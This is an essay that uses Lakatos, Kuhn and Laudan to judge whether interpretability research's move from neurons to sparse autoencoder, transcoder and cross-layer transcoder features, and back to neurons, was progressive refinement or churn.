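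The test separates this kind of persistence from stubbornness. A programme is progressive if each new version adds to the claims of the last and some of the added claims turn out to be true. It is degenerating if new versions only explain failures after the event. Lakatos wanted the claims to grow at every step but allowed the confirmations to come intermittently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, a prediction counts as novel only if rival theories and conventional wisdom don't already make it. Halley's use of Newton's theory to predict when and where a comet would return is an example, because nobody could have worked that out without the theory.

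Kuhn (1962) argues in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* that most scientific work is "normal science", which builds on past achievements that a community accepts as its foundation. In a later postscript, Kuhn gave special weight to exemplars. These are solved problems, such as the inclined plane and the conical pendulum, from which students learn to see a new problem as a version of an old one. Before a field has a shared foundation, each writer has to start from the beginning, as writers on optics did before Newton.

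Laudan's unit of analysis is the research tradition, a set of general assumptions about what a domain contains and which methods suit it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Change* explains that Laudan, unlike Lakatos, allowed even a tradition's core assumptions to change. Newtonian physicists, for example, once thought absolute space and time indispensable but had abandoned that view a century later. A tradition makes progress if it gets better at solving problems, including conceptual ones, even when the new theory has less empirical support. The usual objection is that if everything can change, nobody can say when one tradition has ended and another has begun.

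### How chemists changed their unit

In 1815, William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole multiples of hydrogen's. Chlorine, at about 35.5, didn't fit. Prout's supporters blamed impure samples, and their efforts to purify the samples overturned one accepted theory of purification after another. The figure for chlorine stayed the same, and in 1860 the chemist Jean Stas concluded that Prout's idea had no foundation. Lakatos uses the story as an example of a programme that deserved to continue.

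The trouble was a hidden assumption that chemical methods can always separate two pure elements. Ernest Rutherford's school dropped that assumption after 1910. Chlorine has two kinds of atom, now called isotopes, which behave alike in chemical reactions but differ in mass. About three quarters of the atoms have a mass close to 35 and the rest close to 37, which gives an average of 0.75 × 35 + 0.25 × 37 = 35.5. Chemists had to change what they meant by a pure element to accept this, and Lakatos counts the change as an expansion of Prout's programme.

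The chlorine case resembles that of neurons fairly closely. A chemist who took chlorine to be one substance got a number that made no sense, and a researcher who takes a polysemantic neuron to be one detector finds that it responds to both cat faces and car fronts. In both cases, researchers proposed treating the apparent unit as a mixture. Chemists could separate the two kinds of chlorine by physical methods, which gave them independent evidence for the new unit. Interpretability researchers have no such evidence for a language model, and know the correct parts only in toy networks they built themselves.

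The story also shows the risk of judging too early. Stas was a careful chemist with good measurements, and his verdict looked reasonable for about fifty years.

### The units side by side

The table lists the changes from neurons to transcoders and back. It includes the per-layer transcoder because that step changed the reconstruction target from a state of the model to a computation.

| Unit | What researchers decompose | What the units must reconstruct | Main measures of success | What it keeps from earlier work |
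|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron (2020) | One layer of an image model | Nothing | Evidence about single neurons, including a handmade copy | – |
| SAE feature, MLP activations (2023) | The neuron outputs of one layer | The same outputs | Blind ratings, automated scores, share of the layer's effect recovered | Features as directions, and the plan to find features before circuits |
| SAE feature, residual stream (2024) | The stream halfway through the model | The same vector | Variance explained, L0, automated scores, steering | The autoencoder, with a revised penalty |
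| Per-layer transcoder feature (2024) | The computation of one MLP layer | The layer's output, from its input | Damage to predictions at a given L0, blind case studies | The sparse dictionary |
| Crosscoder feature (2024) | The stream at many layers | The vectors at all those layers | Loss at equal size and at equal compute | The autoencoder's loss, summed over layers |
| CLT feature (2025) | The computation of all MLP layers | Every MLP output, from the stream at that layer and earlier ones | Matching next tokens, replacement and completeness scores, interventions | The transcoder's target and the crosscoder's shared activations |
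| Neuron again (2026) | Neuron activations, often with the two poles separate | Nothing, or the layer's output from its strongest neurons | Circuit size for one behaviour, tests of written descriptions, neurons needed per token | Linear contributions with attention frozen |

Lakatos's test requires a hard core, which Anthropic's team never wrote down. A reasonable reconstruction has four parts: models represent concepts as directions in their activations; only a few concepts are active at a time; there are more concepts than neurons, so the model spreads each concept over many neurons; and the features connect into circuits that a person can understand.

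The first and last claims hold in every row of the table, since a neuron is a direction that lies along an axis, and Olah and colleagues already treated it that way in 2020. Sparsity also holds in every row, though it is harder to defend in the last one, where inneratom-ai needed as many as 286,000 neurons per token. Superposition does not hold in the last row if the strong claims for neurons are right. Much of the dispute about refinement and churn therefore depends on whether superposition belongs in the core or the belt.

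### The case for refinement

Newton started with a fixed, point-like sun and one point-like planet. This broke his own third law, which requires the planet to pull on the sun too, so in the next version both moved around a common centre of gravity. Later versions added more planets and replaced the points with balls. According to Lakatos, Newton must have known that the early models were false and could largely foresee what would replace them. A series of false models is therefore normal for a research programme with a plan.

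Anthropic's sequence partly fits this pattern. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues called cross-layer superposition a fundamental problem and said that they would ideally model each MLP layer from input to output. Olah listed cross-layer superposition as a hurdle that July. The crosscoder addressed it in October, and the cross-layer transcoder combined both aims the following March. The team described the problem before it had a solution, which is hard to explain if it was merely replacing one fashionable tool with another.

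The later units also yield more claims that an experiment could refute, which is an increase in content in Lakatos's sense. An SAE for one layer shows which concepts are present there and, with steering, what they do to the output, but it doesn't show how one feature produces the next. A transcoder graph does, and an intervention can test the links it shows. For example, the per-layer and CLT graphs of the Copenhagen prompt differ on whether Denmark features help to maintain the Copenhagen signal, and they can't both be right about the model.

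Tests have confirmed only some of the predictions. The local replacement model's predictions got worse with each layer, but many predictions about the underlying model's final answer held. For example, replacing Texas features with California ones produced "Sacramento".

The discovery that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes is the best candidate for a new fact, because the researchers had expected the opposite. Unlike the return of Halley's comet, it wasn't predicted by theory, since nothing in the theory of features implies that a model will choose "rabbit" before it starts the line. The CLT served instead as an instrument that revealed the planning. The graph did then support a prediction that changing the features at the line break would change the last word, and this held in 70% of the sampled poems.

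Some other findings give less support to the new unit, because researchers could also reach them with other units. Nikankin and colleagues had already found much of the addition mechanism using neurons, and Arora and colleagues later used neurons to trace the two steps from Dallas to Austin.

Kuhn's test gives the refinement view some independent support. The problems researchers use as standard examples have been much more stable than the units used to analyze them. Researchers studied the prompts about the start year of a war using neurons in 2023, transcoder features in 2024 and a CLT in 2025. They traced the Dallas example in Claude with a CLT, replicated it in Gemma and repeated it in Llama with neurons. They studied rhyming with a CLT, per-layer transcoders and the natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in words. Kuhn describes a similar pattern in mechanics. Huyghens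 solved a problem about real pendulums by treating them as collections of Galileo's ideal ones, and Daniel Bernoulli then treated water flowing from a tank like Huyghens's pendulum.

Anthropic's researchers were still using SAE features in 2026, both in safety audits and as units in some of their graphs.

A sceptic can answer that these successes were selected. Lindsey and colleagues judged that they got satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. Studies of the same problem also don't always find the same answer. On the start-year prompts, the neurons found in 2023 followed the rule more cleanly than Goodfire's CLT features did.

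The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Lakatos's method is nearly empty without some way to measure a theory's empirical content. Nobody has counted how many testable claims a CLT supports compared with an SAE. The examples show that CLTs support a new kind of claim, which is enough to call the shift progressive, but they don't show how large the gain was.

### The case for churn

The word "feature" remained in use through each change of unit, but its meaning changed. An SAE feature describes a state of the model, while a transcoder feature represents a piece of computation. A crosscoder feature's direction changes from layer to layer.

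Kuhn saw this as typical of revolutions. Newton and Einstein both used the word "mass", but Newton's mass is conserved and Einstein's can be converted into energy. In the postscript, Kuhn added that some laws also work as definitions. Ohm's law could be true only once physicists had redefined "current" and "resistance", so it met strong opposition. The Joule-Lenz law, about the heat that a current produces, met less opposition because it used terms that everyone already understood.

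The claim that features are the fundamental units of neural networks may also be partly a definition. If a feature is whatever the latest method returns, no experiment could disprove the claim. The change in what "feature" means also had practical consequences. Olah admitted in 2025 that he had underappreciated how much the move to transcoders raised the risk of describing the wrong mechanism.

Defenders can point out that chemists were right to change the meaning of "pure element", and that Elhage and colleagues warned in 2022 against settling on a definition of a feature too early. One requirement also stayed the same. Researchers kept testing features by changing them and observing the model's behaviour, as they did with the Arabic feature in 2023 and the rhyme features in 2025. This defence shows that the word "feature" still has meaning, but it applies equally well to neurons, so it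 can't show that learned features are the better unit.

A second complaint is that the measures of success changed with the units, and often favoured the newest one. Counting features across the whole model favours crosscoders, the replacement score favours the CLT's shorter paths, and the neuron circuits for "is" and "are" had to explain only one choice. Kuhn described a similar problem, in which each side in a dispute meets most of the standards it sets for itself. The two sides then disagree about which problems matter most, and the experiments can't settle that.

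The complaint is fair, but more can be compared than it suggests. Anthropic used the sorting test on autoencoders in 2024 and on CLTs in 2025, and Shabalin and Piotrowski used it on neurons in 2026. Ameisen and colleagues also ran CLTs, per-layer transcoders and neurons through the same measures. The rankings on these shared tests changed over time. Neurons were far behind in 2025 and roughly tied with transcoder features in 2026, but only when the test was limited to the strongest examples.

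Laudan's standard avoids some of this difficulty because it depends on what problems a tradition has solved. Olah's July 2024 list of hurdles is useful here because the team wrote it before having the tools meant to overcome them.

| Hurdle in July 2024 | Later work | What was still missing in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing features | A CLT with 30 million features | It left about a fifth of Claude 3.5 Haiku's MLP output unexplained |
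| Cross-layer superposition | Crosscoders and CLTs, whose features span layers | Assurance that these features don't skip steps that the model takes |
| Attention superposition | QK attributions, which show why a head attends to a position | An account of how positions compete for a head's attention, and of functions that heads share |
| Interference weights | A detailed study of a one-layer model | A way to read the weights of a large model across all inputs |
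| Zooming out | Grouping of features by hand, and attempts to automate it | An overview of a whole model |

Cross-layer superposition is the only hurdle for which the team built a dedicated tool that worked at scale, and that tool made faithfulness a more serious problem. That is a modest record for more than two years, but the work did progress, because in 2025 the team could explain why attention moved a piece of information, which it could not do in 2024.

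Some changes also lost explanations that the previous method had provided. Philosophers call this Kuhn-loss, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* describes it as a normal part of scientific revolutions, though the new theory must still solve more problems than it gives up. The older chemistry explained why metals resemble one another by saying they all contained a substance called phlogiston. Lavoisier's chemistry had no such explanation, and for much of the nineteenth century chemists no longer regarded its absence as a fault.

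The loop between Copenhagen and Denmark, which appears with per-layer transcoders but not with a CLT, is a small case of the same kind. The linear connection between features, which Kamath and colleagues gave up when they returned to SAEs to explain attention, is another. Anthropic's December 2026 priorities update changed the standard, and the team now judges much of its work by whether it will help safety research within 18 months.

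### What the neuron results do to superposition

The return to neurons is the strongest evidence for churn. The team moved from neurons to features because it believed models spread concepts over many neurons. If Cammarata is right that about 90% of neuron poles in a current model have one main function, the move addressed a problem that large models mostly don't have.

A prediction of the theory has also failed in one case. Superposition implies that the neurons in Cammarata's smaller image models should mix unrelated concepts, but they were coarser instead. For Lakatos, a failed prediction counts more against a theory than a result it leaves unexplained.

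Shabalin and Piotrowski's recurrence test is harder to answer. Apart from the copies of neurons, only about one in a hundred of the large transcoder's features reappeared in a second training run. Limited dictionary size seems a weak explanation for these transcoders. A model may have far more concepts than any dictionary has room for, so two runs may pick different real ones, but a dictionary should find the most common concepts first, as Peng and colleagues argue. Both runs should then agree on a large group of features, yet only 22,000 of the million recurred.

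The defenders' better answer is that superposition contains two claims, and the neuron results weaken only the first. The first is that the model spreads each concept over many neurons. The second is that the residual stream holds more directions than it has dimensions, so the directions overlap. A model has far more neurons than its residual stream has dimensions, so the vectors that the neurons write could not all be perpendicular even if every neuron stood for exactly one concept. Turner and colleagues point out that the interference weights remain whether the analysis uses features or neurons.

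The neuron results also came partly from transcoders, the method they call into question. The transcoders could learn any direction, and in the late layers of larger models they often learned the directions of neurons. Researchers would have learned little from a dictionary that always produced evidence for superposition. In the early layers, and for many rare phrases, the same transcoders learned features that matched no neuron. Facts also remained spread across neurons in Shone and Dunlap's tests, although those neurons were related to one another.

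If superposition over neurons is part of the protective belt, researchers can give it up for late layers, keep it for early ones and continue the programme. If it is part of the core, the neuron results refute the programme in the models where they hold. The 2020 plan supports the first reading, because it proposed features and circuits and treated neurons as an acceptable kind of feature. But on that reading the core is compatible with neurons, autoencoder features and transcoder features, so it specifies very little about what the parts of a model are.

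Laudan's account allows a tradition's core to change, so the objection about identity applies. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests looking at the social and historical context to decide whether a tradition has survived. By that criterion, this one has. Cammarata worked with Olah on the 2020 circuits research, Piotrowski helped build the circuit-tracer library before writing about neurons, and the two *Returning to the Neuron Basis* papers came from Anthropic's Fellows programme.

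### A paradigm in crisis

*Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (June 2025), by the interpretability researcher Lee Sharkey, applies Kuhn to the field and disputes the common remark that it has no paradigm yet. Sharkey argues that the field inherited one from computational neuroscience and connectionism, including the ideas that networks represent things, that representations can be spread over many units, and that they can overlap. The methods came from there too. Researchers look for the examples that activate a neuron most strongly, as Hubel and Wiesel did with the brain in 1959, and switch off parts of a model much as neuroscientists cool parts of a brain.

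Within this paradigm, Sharkey distinguishes two "waves", or smaller paradigms. The first, from about 2012 to 2021, studied neurons and ended in a crisis over polysemanticity. The second began in 2022 with *Toy Models of Superposition* and adopted sparse dictionaries. Sharkey thought it had also entered a crisis by 2025, which he attributed largely to the negative results that Smith and colleagues at DeepMind had published in March.

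Many anomalies remain unsolved. Researchers have no satisfactory definition of a feature. Features split and absorb one another, which suggests that sparsity isn't quite the right thing to optimise. Researchers have partial answers for representations that span layers or attention heads, but Sharkey argues that these answers are inconsistent with one another or don't address the other anomalies. *Circuit Tracing* is one of the partial answers, though Sharkey also praises it as real progress within the second wave.

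This makes the move from SAEs to CLTs look much less dramatic. Researchers were doing normal science, modifying a shared method to deal with known anomalies. The broader doubt is whether dictionaries of activations are the right approach at all.

Sharkey suggests an alternative called parameter decomposition, which breaks up the model's weights instead of its activations. The components must add up exactly to the original weights, as few as possible should be needed on any input, and each should be as simple as possible. Sharkey calls these components mechanisms and defines a feature as a property of the input that activates one. Because the components must add up to the real weights, no mechanism can be missing, and there is a limit to how finely they can split. Filan (2025), in *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, discusses an early version with Sharkey. The post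 stresses that the benefits were still theoretical and that the method was not robust or scalable enough to demonstrate them.

Adam Shai replied by replacing "parameter" with "activation" in some of Sharkey's paragraphs. They then read almost equally well as an argument that ordinary dictionary learning was a new paradigm, which Shai did not believe. Sharkey answered that the post had not called parameter decomposition a new paradigm or even a new wave. Shai also suggested that people use "feature" loosely, sometimes for any representation and sometimes for whatever an SAE returns, while assuming without saying so that it must matter to the mechanism. That would explain why papers on every kind of unit include interventions.

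Another reader, TsviBT, asked what to call a field that has no remotely satisfactory paradigm for the parts that matter most. Sharkey had already written that people can be unhappy with a paradigm that nonetheless exists, and he conceded in the discussion that the question is subjective and probably has little effect on what researchers should do. Someone who sees the field as a branch of machine learning could reasonably call it pre-paradigmatic.

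A 2024 essay, *mech interp lacks good paradigms*, takes the less optimistic view. It uses a thought experiment from neuroscience about a microprocessor, a system that people understand completely. Researchers who disabled its parts one at a time would learn very little about how it is organised. The essay also imagines people studying a quantity that rises both when a system gets warmer and when two gases mix. They might well call it polysemantic, although a physicist would recognise it as entropy.

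Whether a unit has one meaning depends partly on the observer's concepts. The neuron for John the Ripper and the fourth Gospel looked like a mixture until Shone and Dunlap examined its output. Some of the polysemanticity that led researchers away from neurons could also have reflected concepts they lacked, although it is hard to imagine one that unites academic citations, HTTP requests and Korean text.

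One possible answer is to judge explanations by description length instead of human recognition, as Sharkey proposes. The best decomposition is then the one that gives the shortest complete account of how the network behaves on its data. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found that a version of this criterion could favour SAEs that are hard for a person to read. That result doesn't refute Sharkey's version, which measures the length of a description of the weights, but it shows that the shortest description and the most readable one can differ. Researchers haven't agreed on which to prefer.

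Kuhn's test therefore gives a mixed result. Researchers share problems and many methods, unlike writers on optics before Newton, but they lack the shared standard for a finished solution that normal science needs.

### Who claimed a settled recipe

A recipe would specify for another lab which activations to decompose, what the units must reconstruct, how many units there should be and how sparse, and how to tell when the result is correct. Anthropic's papers gave detailed instructions for training dictionaries, but the team never claimed the instructions were final.

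The closest case is the 2023 statement that the next main obstacle was "engineering rather than science", which was too optimistic. Three months later the team was testing networks much like transcoders, and all five of Olah's hurdles in 2024 raised scientific questions as well as engineering ones. But in the 2023 paper, Bricken and colleagues were also agnostic about whether models are really made of features, and said they had no reliable score for judging a dictionary.

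The next candidate is the list of choices that Ameisen and colleagues considered robust, though they also expected better methods than the cross-layer transcoder. Two months earlier, Joshua Batson and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic had co-written a long review, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, with Sharkey, Chughtai and many others (2025). Sharkey claimed that the field had a paradigm and that its current wave was in crisis. Cammarata presented the boldest claim for neurons as a working hypothesis.

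The objection that constant replacement undercuts a settled recipe is therefore aimed at a claim these researchers didn't make. But each paper could leave readers with the impression that the newest unit was the one the field had been looking for. Two changes of target in eighteen months, from MLP activations to the residual stream and then to MLP computations, are good evidence against that impression.

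A research programme can change its methods and still be settled, but only if researchers agree on what they are looking for and what would count as progress. The goal has been fairly stable since 2020, when Olah and colleagues proposed finding interpretable features and then the circuits that connect them. Researchers still have no common measure of progress, and this does more to sustain the charge of churn than any single change of unit. Without one, CLTs can do best on replacement scores, per-layer transcoders on some tests of faithfulness, and neurons on circuit size, and nobody has to concede that another unit is better.

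Anthropic's change of priorities doesn't settle the matter either. Lakatos remarks that setbacks lead most scientists to leave a programme for others that offer "cheaper successes", and that this alone doesn't eliminate it. A programme is eliminated only when a rival explains what it explained and more, and this usually becomes clear only years later. Neurons and parameter components compete with circuits in tracing a computation, but descriptions of activations in words, though easier to produce and already useful, don't yet do so.
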